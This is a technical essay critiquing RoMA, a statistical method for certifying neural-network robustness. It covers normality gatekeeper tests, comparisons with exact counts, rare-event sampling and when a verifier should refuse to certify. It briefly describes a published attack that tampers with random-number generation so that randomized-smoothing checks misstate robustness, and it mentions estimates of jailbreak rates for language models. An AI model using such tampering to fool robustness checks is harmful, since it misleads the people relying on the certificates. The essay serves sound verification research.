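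Simulations have measured this effect for the t-test, which compares means and assumes normal data. In a 2006 study that both later papers describe, Schucany and Ng applied a t-test to samples that had passed a normality test. When the samples came from an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the false-alarm rate rose well above the intended 5%, and larger samples raised it further.

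Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, extended this to comparisons of two groups. They drew both groups from the same distribution, so every reported difference was a false alarm. With 30 exponential values per group and no preliminary test, the t-test gave a false alarm 4.7% of the time. When both samples passed a preliminary normality test, the rate was 10.8% with a cut-off of 0.005 and 17.0% with a cut-off of 0.10. When the preliminary test was applied to the two groups' deviations from their means together, the false alarm rate reached 71%.

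A stricter preliminary test therefore made the results worse for the samples that passed. Fewer exponential samples pass a strict test, but those that do are less typical of the distribution they came from. Something similar could happen with RoMA. If a score distribution has a long upper tail, the samples that look normal will tend to be those missing the highest scores, and these give the lowest estimates of p.

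But when Rochon and colleagues used a rank test that doesn't assume normality for samples that failed the normality test, the overall false-alarm rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.6% across all distributions and settings. In the worst cases, the preliminary test rejected normality so often that the t-test was almost never used. They conclude that testing first is formally incorrect but did little harm in their examples.

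This offers little reassurance about RoMA. The t-test concerns means, and the mean of a large sample is close to normally distributed even if the individual values aren't. Estimates of a distribution's far tail don't benefit from this effect. The preliminary test was also good at detecting the distributions that Rochon and colleagues used, whereas RoMA's test has almost no power against failures too rare to appear in the sample.

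The third reason is that users may try again after a refusal. Rochon and colleagues consider the high error rates among passing samples mainly theoretical, because they would matter only if researchers kept sampling until their data passed. They call this scenario "rather unlikely". But Levy and Katz advise users to enlarge the sample after a refusal, which is close to that scenario. A user who follows this advice and reports only the attempt that passed gets the error rate among passing samples, not the lower rate of the whole procedure.

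Shamsudheen and Hennig also present a case for testing first. They point out that most studies critical of this approach simulate one distribution at a time. If the data always come from the same distribution, one main method is always the best choice, so a preliminary test can't improve on it. In practice, some data sets satisfy the assumption and others don't. Their simulation mixes normal data with data from a very heavy-tailed distribution. For most proportions of the two, using a normality test to choose between a t-test and a rank test detected real differences more often than always using either one.

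They prove that some mixture with this advantage exists if four conditions hold. The method that relies on the assumption must be better when the assumption is true, and the alternative must be better when it is false. The preliminary test must reject more often when the assumption is false, and its result must be independent of the main tests' results. They note that near-independence is enough.

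RoMA's gatekeeper test has some of these merits. Most of the image scores that Levy and Katz examined weren't normal before rescaling, and in their second example the test prevented an estimate about seven times too low. The choice of test and cut-off also agrees with the best advice available. According to Shamsudheen and Hennig, a 2013 study by Keselman and colleagues found the Anderson–Darling test the most effective at detecting departures from normality that matter for the t-test, and recommended a cut-off of 0.15 or 0.20. But the positive result concerns a choice between two methods, and RoMA has only one. Its test is also hardly more likely to reject when failing inputs are rare than when there are none.

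### Faults that leave the scores looking normal

Scores can be normally distributed even when the perturbations came from the wrong distribution. Suppose a programming error halves the size of every perturbation. If the scores respond linearly, their standard deviation also halves and they remain just as close to normal. In Levy and Katz's first worked example, z would double from 1.71 to 3.42, and the estimated failure probability would fall from 4.35% to about 0.03%. Counting failures among the same perturbations would also give too low an estimate.

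The fault can also be deliberate. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) showed that someone who tampers with a computer's source of random numbers can make randomized smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered numbers still passed the randomness tests that NIST, the US standards institute, recommends. Distribution-free methods, including the counting used in smoothing, don't protect against this because their guarantees assume that the draws are independent and come from the stated distribution. The tester has to ensure both by other means.

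RoMA's normality test would probably catch one common fault, which is starting ten parallel processes from the same random seed. The processes then produce ten copies of the same 100 perturbations. If a counting method found no failures among them, it would report an upper limit of 0.46% for p, although 100 distinct draws support a limit of only 4.5%. Copying a sample ten times multiplies A² by ten, so the scores would almost certainly fail RoMA's test.

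Rounding can cause errors at both ends of the procedure. At the input end, Dahiya and colleagues recount a flaw that Ilya Mironov found in 2012 in textbook code for generating a certain kind of random noise. Because of the way computers store fractions, the noise did not follow the intended distribution, and this broke the privacy guarantees that depended on it.

RoMA returns Φ(z), which is often very close to 1. The result rounds to exactly 1 when z is above about 5.4 in single precision, which many networks use, or above about 8.3 in double precision. Subtracting it from 1 then gives a failure probability of zero. Software can avoid this by computing the small upper tail directly.

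A network's answer can depend on how many inputs the computer processes at once, because some compilers choose different low-level routines for different batch sizes, and these can round differently. Samplers usually run perturbed inputs in large batches for speed, but a camera system may process one image at a time.

Li and colleagues checked about 100,000 perturbed inputs for such effects. They ran the same batch ten times, changed the order of its inputs, and replaced half of them with perturbations of another image. None of this changed any labels. But with Nvidia's compiler TensorRT, running each input alone instead of in a batch of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 labels for a small digit classifier and 1 of 25,600 for a larger network that reads house numbers. With PyTorch's compiler TorchInductor, it changed none.

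Li and colleagues conclude that a certificate applies only to the batch size at which the tester ran the network. To extend it to inputs run alone, the tester can increase the bound on the failure probability by the probability that the label changes with the batch size, because an input that fails alone either fails in the batch too or receives a different label there. For the digit classifier, the observed rate of label changes was about 0.016%, which is small compared with θ = 1% but larger than the 0.010% failure probability implied by a z-score of 3.71.

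## How do the gated estimates compare with exact answers?

For some small networks, a computer can calculate the violation probability p exactly, which allows a direct check of RoMA's estimates. Levy and colleagues made this check using an algorithm called Exact Count in the 2025 paper that also applied RoMA to language models.

### How Exact Count works

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, introduced Exact Count to measure how many inputs violate a property, where an ordinary verifier only determines whether any do. The algorithm runs a formal verifier on the whole set of allowed inputs and then on smaller and smaller parts of it:

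1. Search the region for an input that violates the property. If there is none, the whole region is safe.
2. Otherwise, search for an input that satisfies the property. If there is none, the whole region is unsafe.
3. If the region contains both kinds of input, cut it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

For uniform draws, the violation probability p is the combined size of the unsafe regions divided by the size of the whole set. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, each varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 possible combinations, 8,951 violate the property, so p is 87.7%.

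This counting problem is provably #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of finding a single violation. In practice, the number of regions grows so quickly that Exact Count works only for very small networks.

### Six networks with a known answer

Levy and colleagues wrote their own version of Exact Count and ran it on networks that Marzari and colleagues had generated at random. The networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six of them. The table converts the published robustness scores into violation probabilities.

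| Inputs | Exact p | RoMA's estimate of p | Time for Exact Count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 s | 487 s |
| 2 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 s | 458 s |
| 2 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 s | 466 s |
| 5 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| 5 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| 5 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 s | 444 s |

Every estimate is within one percentage point of the exact value. Four of the six overstate robustness, including the two with the largest errors. Six results are too few to establish a bias, since an unbiased method would overstate robustness in at least four of six cases 34% of the time. But the error matters for the network in the fourth row, where RoMA estimated robustness at 90.36% and the exact value is 89.40%. A user with a threshold of θ = 10% would have certified this network, although its violation probability is above that limit.

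The comparison gives little evidence about RoMA's accuracy on rare failures, because the true failure probabilities range from about 11% to 95%. Simple counting works well in this range: the root-mean-square error of RoMA's six estimates is 0.58 percentage points, and counting the failures in about 5,000 draws would give errors of the same size. Levy and colleagues don't give the number of draws for this comparison, but each RoMA run took about eight minutes. Running one of the five-input networks takes about 1,200 multiplications. At a billion multiplications per second, a computer could make nearly 400 million draws in eight minutes and estimate p to within about 0.005 percentage points.

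Even if the scores were exactly normal, fitting a curve would help little on these six networks. With the same number of draws, its typical error would be 19% to 28% smaller than that of counting. At a failure probability of p = 0.01%, the error would be about 89% smaller, ignoring any error in the Box–Cox exponent λ. RoMA is meant for failure probabilities that small, but those of the six networks are much larger.

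Levy and colleagues also don't report whether the scores from these networks passed the normality test. It seems doubtful that the scores from the two-input networks did. The draws covered the whole square of possible inputs, so if a network's output were linear, it would be a weighted sum of two uniformly distributed numbers, and its histogram would be a triangle or a trapezium. A power transformation can't turn such a symmetrical shape into a bell curve. The six results may therefore be estimates that RoMA would have withheld under its own rules.

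The exact values are slightly uncertain. For the three two-input networks, the new version of Exact Count gives violation rates 0.10 to 0.22 percentage points higher than the 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05% that Marzari and colleagues published. Two exact counts of the same network should agree, so at least one version must be slightly wrong or stop dividing regions too early. The discrepancy hardly matters when p is 55%, but an error of 0.2 points would make the method useless for checking a failure probability below 0.1%.

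Later papers base strong claims on this comparison. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026), the conference version of the study, reports accuracy "within 1% deviation" and a reduction in verification time "from hours to minutes". In the runs that finished, though, Exact Count took at most 62 minutes and was faster than RoMA on two networks. Levy and Perl conclude from the small error that statistical verification can provide the assurances needed in mission-critical domains. But an error of one percentage point is ten million times the one-in-a-billion failure probability that Levy and Katz cite for aircraft.

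### The collision-avoidance networks

Levy and colleagues also tested five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the highest score when an intruder is far away and much slower than the user's aircraft. Exact Count failed to finish within 24 hours on any of the five networks, while RoMA returned an estimate for each in under 16 minutes.

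Levy and colleagues describe these estimates as accurate, but Exact Count provided no true values to compare them with. However, Marzari and colleagues had published intervals for the same five networks using CountingProVe, a faster randomized method. It repeatedly splits the input region into two parts with about equal numbers of sampled violations and keeps one part at random. Once the region is small enough for an exact count, it scales the result up to the whole region and lowers it slightly to get a lower limit on the violation rate. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives the upper limit.

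| ACAS Xu network | RoMA's estimate of p | Interval from CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.82% | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.76% | 1.23% to 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 1.04% | 0.74% to 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.91% | 1.67% to 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.79% | 2.35% to 5.22% |

All five RoMA estimates lie inside the intervals, but the intervals are too wide for this to confirm much. For network 2.1, the true rate could be six times RoMA's estimate. Marzari and colleagues state that the intervals have at least 99% confidence. Their proof supports this for each limit separately, but since either limit can be wrong, it guarantees only about 98.4% for both together.

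A much better reference value would have been easy to get. If p is 0.82%, counting failures in a million fresh draws would estimate it to within about 0.02 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a network this small can process a million inputs very quickly.

### The typing-error experiment

The typing-error experiment is more informative about the gatekeeper test because its scores failed the normality test, even after rescaling, and it has an exact answer. The table compares the average robustness over the 500 sampled sentences with the average over every possible typo in all 1,821 test sentences.

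| Version of BERT | Average from the sample | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 94.44% | 94.61% |
| Final checkpoint | 93.94% | 93.84% |

The sampled averages are within 0.17 percentage points of the exact ones and rank the two versions correctly. Such close agreement may be partly luck, because if robustness varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the choice of 500 sentences alone would typically shift the average by about 0.4 points.

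The gatekeeper test may have been too strict and rejected a usable estimate. Levy and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that RoMA's results may still help users choose between models when the scores aren't normal, though without the formal guarantee. This seems reasonable for someone who only wants to know which of two models is more robust to typing errors.

The other interpretation is that averaging over a data set hides the errors the test protects against. Suppose 80% of the sentences have a true failure probability of 0.1%, and RoMA reports one in a million for all of them. These estimates are a thousand times too low, but they shift the average by only 0.08 percentage points, which is less than either of the observed differences. The average depends mainly on sentences that fail often, and the normal curve hardly matters for those.

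I find the second interpretation more convincing for certification, because a RoMA certificate applies to one input and its main risk is that a rare failure goes unnoticed.

 

Two details of the experiment are also unclear. Levy and colleagues report a single normality test result for typing errors, but for word replacements they report the share of sentences that passed. If they pooled all 250,000 scores, the test would almost certainly have failed even if each sentence's scores were normal, because the averages differ between sentences. They also describe robustness in the word-replacement experiment as the percentage of altered sentences that kept a score above 0.5 for the correct label, which suggests they counted those sentences. If they counted failures for typing errors too, ordinary sampling would produce the close agreement, so it is not evidence about the normal curve.

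None of the four experiments compares the accuracy of estimates that passed the test with the accuracy of those that failed:

| Experiment | Normality test | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Six random networks | not reported | exact |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | not reported | wide intervals |
| Word replacements in BERT | most sentences passed | none |
| Typing errors in BERT | failed | exact average only |

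### What happened with CLEVER

CLEVER, which uses the steepest slopes in a sample to estimate a safe distance, has a longer record of outside criticism. Its developers, Weng and colleagues, took the high pass rates in their goodness-of-fit tests as evidence that the fitted curve estimates the steepest slope well. They had no exact safe distances to compare with, but they ran attacks. A successful attack shows that the true safe distance is at most the size of the perturbation it used, so any larger estimate is wrong.

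Their published averages show that a good fit doesn't ensure a correct estimate. For a simple classifier of CIFAR-10 images, every fit passed when the target was the runner-up label. But the average estimated safe distance was 0.599, and an attack on the same images needed an average perturbation of only 0.262. A digit classifier with a modified ReLU had the lowest pass rate, 93.3%. Its average estimate was also too large, at 3.312 compared with 2.349 for the attack, but that is about 1.4 times the attack's average, compared with 2.3 times for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

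Such errors can arise through gradient masking, as in Goodfellow's staircase example, where rounding the input makes nearly every sampled slope zero. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. This satisfies CLEVER's condition, but random samples will still miss the ramps if they are narrow enough. For one colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, CLEVER samples about 1.6 billion pixel values. If the ramps took up one trillionth of each value's range, the chance of hitting any of them would be about 0.2%.

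Rounding inside a computer can also hide slopes. Goodfellow further complained that CLEVER fails silently, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has broken down. This is a reason to use a gatekeeper test. Such a test could detect the failure in the staircase example, because 500 identical slopes of zero don't resemble a sample from any continuous distribution.

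Milder masking could still pass. For example, a network might add the outputs of two equally sensitive parts, only one of which rounds the input first. The sampled slopes would vary in the usual way but reflect only half of the network's sensitivity. CLEVER would then estimate a safe distance about twice the correct one, and the fit could still look good.

In their reply, Weng and colleagues argue that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know about any rounding step and can correct for it. They tested this correction on 100 ImageNet images preprocessed with coarser colours or JPEG compression, both of which mask slopes. The estimated safe distances were 19% to 28% shorter than without the preprocessing, so masking no longer made the network look more robust. They conclude that this resolves Goodfellow's concerns.

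The reply resolves the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that users can get reasonable estimates if they know about the masking and remove it. The reply doesn't help users detect masking they don't know about. It also gives no goodness-of-fit results for the altered networks, so readers can't tell whether a test would have given a warning.

RoMA doesn't use slopes, so gradient masking doesn't affect it directly. The equivalent problem for RoMA is that its sample can miss a small group of failing inputs. CLEVER's developers could look inside the network for the cause and correct for it, but a RoMA user with black-box access can't.

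### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would use networks with known failure probabilities below 0.1%, ideally down to one in a million or less. The tester would record RoMA's errors separately for scores that passed the normality test immediately, passed after rescaling, or failed. For the scores that failed, the tester would have to calculate the estimate that RoMA normally withholds.

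Reference values of roughly this size already exist. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) compare several methods on three other ACAS Xu networks, whose exact violation rates are 1.43%, 0.15% and 2.20%. Within an hour, their verifier proved that the lowest rate lies between 0.08% and 0.29%. Smaller input regions could provide cases with rarer failures.

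Testers should check which event a published value refers to. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also gives bounds for this ACAS Xu property. It treats the unsafe case as "clear of conflict" having the lowest output, whereas Marzari and colleagues describe the unsafe case as "clear of conflict" having the highest score.

A long enough count can also provide the reference value, so formal verifiers aren't essential. At the 4,500 images per second that Levy and Katz achieved, ten million draws around one photograph would take 37 minutes. If p is 0.01%, about 1,000 of them would fail, which determines p to within about 6% of its value. Repeating this for 100 photographs would take less than three days. These draws would have to be separate from the 1,000 or so that RoMA uses.

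The errors should be expressed as ratios, because an estimate of 0.001% for a true value of 0.1% is a hundred times too low but differs by only 0.099 percentage points. RoMA's estimates should also have confidence intervals, so that ordinary sampling error doesn't hide errors caused by the curve.

The normality test would be worth its refusals if estimates that passed were much more accurate than those that failed, but not if the two groups had similar errors. Soundness is a stricter requirement. A tester would need at least 299 passes on different networks above the threshold, with no false certificates, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such passes lead to one. Even then, the result would apply only to networks like those tested, because no experiment can remove the assumption-free limit.

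Boetius and colleagues report a similar result for ε-ProVe, another sampling method, which returns an upper limit on the violation rate with 99.9% confidence. The limits for their three networks were 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52%, about two to five times the exact rates. A user of ε-ProVe would therefore have refused some acceptable networks, but would not have certified any of the three at a threshold below its true violation rate.

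## When should a method refuse, and what can it do instead?

A user learns very different things from a "Fail" in RoMA and a missing verdict in ProCerDCL, though the two outcomes may look the same.

### What the user still knows

| Ground for refusal | Example | What the user still knows |
|---|---|---|
| The interval contains θ | 5 failures in 1,000 draws, θ = 1% | p is between about 0.13% and 1.3% |
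| The draws or the error budget run out | ProCerDCL reaches its cap | the latest interval |
| An assumption test fails | the scores are not normal, even after rescaling | the number of failures and its binomial bound |
| The claim goes beyond the sample | θ = one in a billion, 1,000 clean draws | p is at most 0.46% |
| The draws or the execution are unreliable | parallel processes share a random seed | individual failures that someone can reproduce |

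In the first row, each limit has a 1% chance of being wrong. The interval doesn't settle whether p is below 1%, but it rules out 2%. A user who could accept a threshold of 1.5% has a certificate. They may choose that threshold after seeing the result, because the confidence level of the upper limit doesn't depend on θ.

A tester who runs out of draws can resume later if they used a confidence sequence. As Voráček points out, an ordinary interval doesn't allow this because it has already used up the whole error budget α.

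A failed normality test is evidence that a normal curve doesn't fit the scores. It doesn't show that the network lacks robustness, because a network that never fails can still have scores with two peaks.

RoMA has no safeguard for the case in the fourth row. A sound method would also refuse when τ lies far above every score in the sample, unless the user can justify the curve on other grounds.

The last row is the worst case because the counts lose their meaning, but a failing input that anyone can rerun is still evidence of a failure.

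### What each mistake costs

Suppose a false certificate costs F and refusing a good network costs R. If the probability that a network is bad (p above θ), given the evidence, is π, then certifying it costs πF on average and refusing it costs (1 − π)R. Certifying is cheaper if

π < R/(F + R)

If a false certificate is 100 times as costly as a wrong refusal, π must be below about 1%.

Like the regulator's share of false certificates, π depends on a prior, which is an estimate of how common bad networks are before testing. This is therefore not an error budget of 1%, although it looks like one.

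The table shows how much the average loss from testing 1,000 networks at θ = 1% depends on the prior. A wrong refusal counts as 1 and a false certificate as 100. Bad networks have a violation probability just above 1%, and good ones have 0.5%. The loss does not include the sampling itself.

| Bad networks among 1,000 | Refuse all | 459 draws, no failures | 5,000 draws, up to 33 failures | 10,000 draws, up to 70 failures |
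|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 901 | 56 | 4 |
| 100 | 900 | 909 | 112 | 12 |
| 500 | 500 | 946 | 363 | 48 |
| 900 | 100 | 983 | 613 | 84 |

All three testing rules keep the chance of certifying any given bad network below 1%. Yet with 100 or more bad networks, the 459-draw rule does worse than refusing every network without testing. The 5,000-draw rule is worthwhile when half the networks are bad but not when 90% are. The last rule beats blanket refusal in every row, because it certifies a bad network only 0.09% of the time and a good one 99.7% of the time. With enough draws, the expected share of bad networks hardly affects whether to test or refuse.

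A fixed α needs no prior, and its guarantee holds whether 10 or 900 of the networks are bad. This is an advantage for a new kind of system, which has no track record for estimating the share of bad networks. The drawback is that α doesn't measure whether the testing was worth doing.

A single figure for F is also a simplification, because a network with p = 1.01% does hardly more harm than one that meets the limit, while a network with p = 2% does more. However, a network with p = 2% passes the 459-draw rule less than 0.01% of the time, so most false certificates go to networks that narrowly miss the requirement, at least when the method is sound.

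Refusing readily suits safety-critical uses, because people can see a refusal at once and respond to it, whereas a false certificate may go unnoticed until the system fails. By then, people may have removed other safeguards because of it. A refusal can also be a warning. In one of Li and colleagues' case studies, a compiler bug corrupted an image classifier. They checked the buggy and corrected versions around the same 30 inputs, with θ = 0.1%. The corrected version received 30 certificates, while the buggy one received 21 negative verdicts, 6 refusals and 3 certificates.

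The case against refusal is that it doesn't make anything safer by itself. Suppose a network with p = 0.5% is refused and its owner keeps an older system that fails on 3% of perturbed inputs. Over a million such inputs, the refusal causes 25,000 additional failures, and R should include them. Owners may also abandon a strict method for weaker evidence. If they replace the 459-draw test with one that requires only 100 clean draws, a network with p = 2% passes 13% of the time.

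How readily a method should refuse therefore depends partly on what it can offer instead.

### The same draws still give a bound

Levy and Katz suggest using a larger sample or evaluating other inputs after a refusal, and they leave more informative output for future work. But RoMA can already provide a useful output by counting how many of the 1,000 scores it has recorded exceed τ.

If none of the 1,000 draws fails, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure probability at α = 1% is 0.46%. The limit is 0.66% after one failure and 0.84% after two. A user with θ = 1% can therefore certify a network with up to two failures in 1,000 draws, whether or not the scores are normal. At ε = 0.04, RoMA gave no score for 952 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, but it could have given a bound for each of them without more draws.

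Rare failures are a good reason not to rely on counting to claim a failure rate of one in a billion, but they don't justify withholding a claim of 0.46%.

It is better to compute this bound every time than only after a refusal. Over all samples, the bound is wrong at most 1% of the time. But if RoMA refuses 10% of the time, all the errors fall among those refusals, and users see the bound only then, up to 10% of the bounds they see could be wrong. Reporting the bound regardless of the normality test keeps that rate to at most 1%. It also gives users whose scores pass the test a figure that doesn't depend on the curve.

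Conformal inference, another distribution-free method, uses the scores themselves. It sorts m scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ℓ. The probability that this score is too low to cover a share 1 − q of future scores is at most the cumulative beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, evaluated at 1 − q. For the highest of 1,000 scores, this bound is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 1% at q = 0.46%. If that score is 0.46, the user can be 99% confident that at most 0.46% of perturbations push a wrong label's score above 0.46, which is more informative than knowing that none of the draws reached 0.6.

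*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same guarantee to networks that label every pixel of an image. The method calculates a range for each label's score at each pixel. If one label's range lies entirely above the others, the method classifies the pixel as robust or non-robust, and if the ranges overlap, it classifies the pixel as "unknown". The result for the whole image is the percentage of robust pixels. A few unknown pixels at the edge of a road therefore don't prevent the method from answering for the rest.

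### More draws or a smaller claim

More draws help when p is well below θ but the interval is still too wide. They don't help when p is just above θ, where no true certificate exists, or when the execution is unreliable. They usually make a failed normality test fail more clearly.

A method can instead keep the threshold and certify a smaller perturbation size ε. Li and colleagues did both when they checked a compiled ResNet-18 image classifier around 50 inputs. They counted a perturbed input as a violation if the original network kept its label and the compiled one did not.

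| Perturbation size | θ | Certified | Average draws per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | 0.1% | 48 of 50 | 36,200 |
| full | 0.01% | 12 of 50 | 1,584,800 |
| half | 0.01% | 50 of 50 | 130,000 |

At the full size, the stricter threshold took more than 40 times as many draws and produced mostly negative verdicts and refusals. Halving the size certified every input with a twelfth of the draws. The half-size certificates are useful only if the system's real disturbances stay within that size, or if the operator can restrict the conditions of use so that they do.

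### Searching for rare failures

For very small θ, independent draws are an inefficient way to look for failures. Multilevel splitting moves the sample towards them instead. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. They measure how close each perturbed input is to failing by subtracting the correct label's score from the highest wrong one, so that a value of zero or more is a failure. The procedure might run like this:

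1. Draw 1,000 perturbed inputs and keep the 100 closest to failing. The value of the 100th becomes the first level.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level or outside the allowed perturbations.
3. Keep the 100 closest to failing, set a new level and repeat.
4. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs fail, and multiply the shares.

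If 300 of 1,000 inputs fail after four rounds of keeping a tenth, the estimate of p is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 0.003%. Every failing input the search finds is a counterexample, even if the estimate is inaccurate. If there are no failures, the levels would keep rising towards zero forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and return zero.

A 2021 paper by Tit, Furon and Rousset also assesses rare failures statistically. Levy and Katz cite it and Webb and colleagues' paper as examples of importance sampling, where a few draws with large weights can ruin an estimate. They add that such approaches typically assume a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Neither objection applies to Webb and colleagues, who reject importance sampling because it works badly with many inputs and state that their method needs no such limit.

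Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million independent draws, but only about 100,000 samples with splitting.

The weak point is step 2. The copies start in the same places and have to spread out until they represent all inputs above the level, but small steps may never reach failing inputs that are isolated. In the earlier example, one perturbed input in 10,000 fails and its score is far from all the others. The first 1,000 draws miss these failing inputs 90% of the time. When they do, the search climbs towards higher scores among ordinary inputs and may report a failure probability near one in a billion.

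No way of choosing inputs avoids this problem entirely. Suppose the perturbed inputs are divided into equally likely groups, each with probability q, and the network fails on every input in one randomly chosen group. A method that runs the network n times hits this group with probability at most nq, even if it uses earlier results to choose each input. If the method always certifies a network without failures, it will certify this one with probability at least 1 − nq. With 100,000 runs and α = 1%, it can't soundly certify a failure probability below about one in 100,000 unless it assumes something about where failures lie, as splitting does by assuming that rising scores lead to them.

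SCARCE replaces the score with a measure of how close an input's internal representation is to those of known failures. For misread digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a conventional splitting method. The paper also estimates how often a group of users, some malicious, would get a language model to break its safety rules. These estimates differed by 2.6% on average from reference values that were uncertain by about 28%, so the comparison can't confirm such high accuracy.

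SCARCE guarantees only a lower limit on the probability of failure, but a positive verdict needs an upper limit. By Ville's inequality, its estimate is more than 100 times too high at most 1% of the time. After an estimate of one in 100,000, the user can therefore conclude with 99% confidence that the true probability is at least one in ten million. The proof also assumes that each level's estimate is, on average, no higher than the true value. Wang and colleagues call this "conservative", but an estimate that is too low makes a system look safer than it is.

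Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each draw to correct for this. It works well when an engineer knows roughly where the failures are. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) used it to estimate how often soil slopes collapse, with a less computationally intensive analysis directing the sampling. From 300 runs of the more intensive model, it estimated a probability of 0.091%, with an interval from 0.065% to 0.12%. With ordinary sampling, the expected number of collapses in 300 runs would be less than one.

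The same study fitted a log-normal curve to an ordinary sample, much as RoMA fits a normal one, and got 0.24%, about 2.7 times the importance-sampling estimate. This was too high because the true tail was thinner than the fitted one, so extrapolating from a fitted curve can also cause unnecessary refusals. The study concludes that estimating the tail accurately requires data from the failure region.

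Rare-event sampling is still difficult when there are several separate failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes an example with only two inputs and three failure regions, where a competing method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, use techniques from evolutionary search to track several regions at once, and report that this avoided the breakdowns of existing methods on a range of test problems. An image has thousands of inputs and an unknown number of failure regions around it. Rare-event sampling is therefore a good way to find failures and justify a negative verdict, but a clean result isn't enough to justify a positive verdict.

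### Calculating the probability from the weights

A user with access to the weights can try to bound p without sampling the network. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses the fact that a ReLU unit is linear once the sign of its input is known. It first computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output and uses them to bound the probability that the property holds from above and below. If these probability bounds don't settle the question, it splits the problem into two cases according to the sign of one unit's input, bounds each case and adds up the results. The number of units is finite, so the bounds eventually meet. In theory, the method is both sound and complete in the formal verifier's sense.

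In practice, BaB-prob refuses by running out of time or memory. Wang and Tsiotras allowed 120 seconds per problem and tested 30 images per network. The better of its two versions solved every problem for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, but only 57% for one with ten layers of 1,024 units. It solved 33% of the problems for a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers of 32 channels. On a benchmark with 100 image categories, they could test only the medium-sized networks because the larger ones didn't fit in GPU memory.

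Which verifier does better also depends a lot on the number of inputs. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, BaB-prob solved 48% of the problems, while the verifier of Boetius and colleagues, which splits the range of inputs, solved 92%. On images, which have many more inputs, BaB-prob solved more problems than the other verifier.

The tested claim was only that, under small random noise, the correct label beats one particular rival at least 95% of the time (θ = 5%). Counting can certify this from 180 draws without a failure, with a 0.01% risk of error, in a fraction of a second on networks of any size.

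The reported results weren't exact either, because Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each case from 100,000 random samples. They did this because exact calculation can be slow with many inputs. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved problems. But the tool kept running until its calculated confidence reached that level or time ran out, and the formula doesn't account for repeated checking. An exact probabilistic verifier is most valuable for small networks and for failure probabilities too low to estimate by counting failures in random samples, provided it computes each case's probability exactly.

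### Asking for proof of near-normality

RoMA assumes that the scores are normal unless the data show otherwise. An equivalence test would instead assume that the distribution differs from a normal one by more than some tolerance, and would pass only if the data ruled this out. A small sample would then lead to refusal, and more draws would make a nearly normal distribution more likely to pass, so testers would no longer have a reason to collect less evidence.

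The difficulty lies in choosing the tolerance. Suppose the test shows that the true cumulative curve is never more than Δ away from the fitted one. The share of scores above τ can then exceed the curve's prediction by up to Δ, so Δ has to be smaller than θ. With a distribution-free band around the sample's cumulative curve, this takes at least

n = ln(2/α)/(2Δ²)

draws, even if the sample matches the fitted curve perfectly. For Δ = 0.1% and α = 1%, that is about 2.6 million draws. Counting can certify θ = 0.1% with 4,603 clean draws.

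An equivalence test therefore cannot justify RoMA's extrapolation. To matter for the result, the tolerance would have to apply to the tail above τ. Testing that requires scores from the tail, which the tester could count directly instead. An equivalence test could still help decide whether the curve is good enough for a rough comparison between two networks.

### Trying again until the test passes

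After a refusal, a user can draw a new sample, choose another ε, pick a different photograph or apply another transformation. Each attempt may be reasonable in itself, but the user shouldn't report only the one that passed, because it may have passed by chance.

Suppose one perturbed input in 1,000 makes a network fail, with a score far above the rest, and the remaining scores are normally distributed. Assume also that RoMA refuses whenever its sample contains a failing input. A sample of 1,000 contains no failing inputs 37% of the time. At least 85% of those samples pass the normality test, and RoMA then reports a tiny failure probability.

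| Attempts allowed, with fresh draws | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 98% |

Most of the discarded samples contained the failures the user needed to know about. If the user had pooled five samples and counted the failures, the chance of finding none in the 5,000 draws would have been 0.7%.

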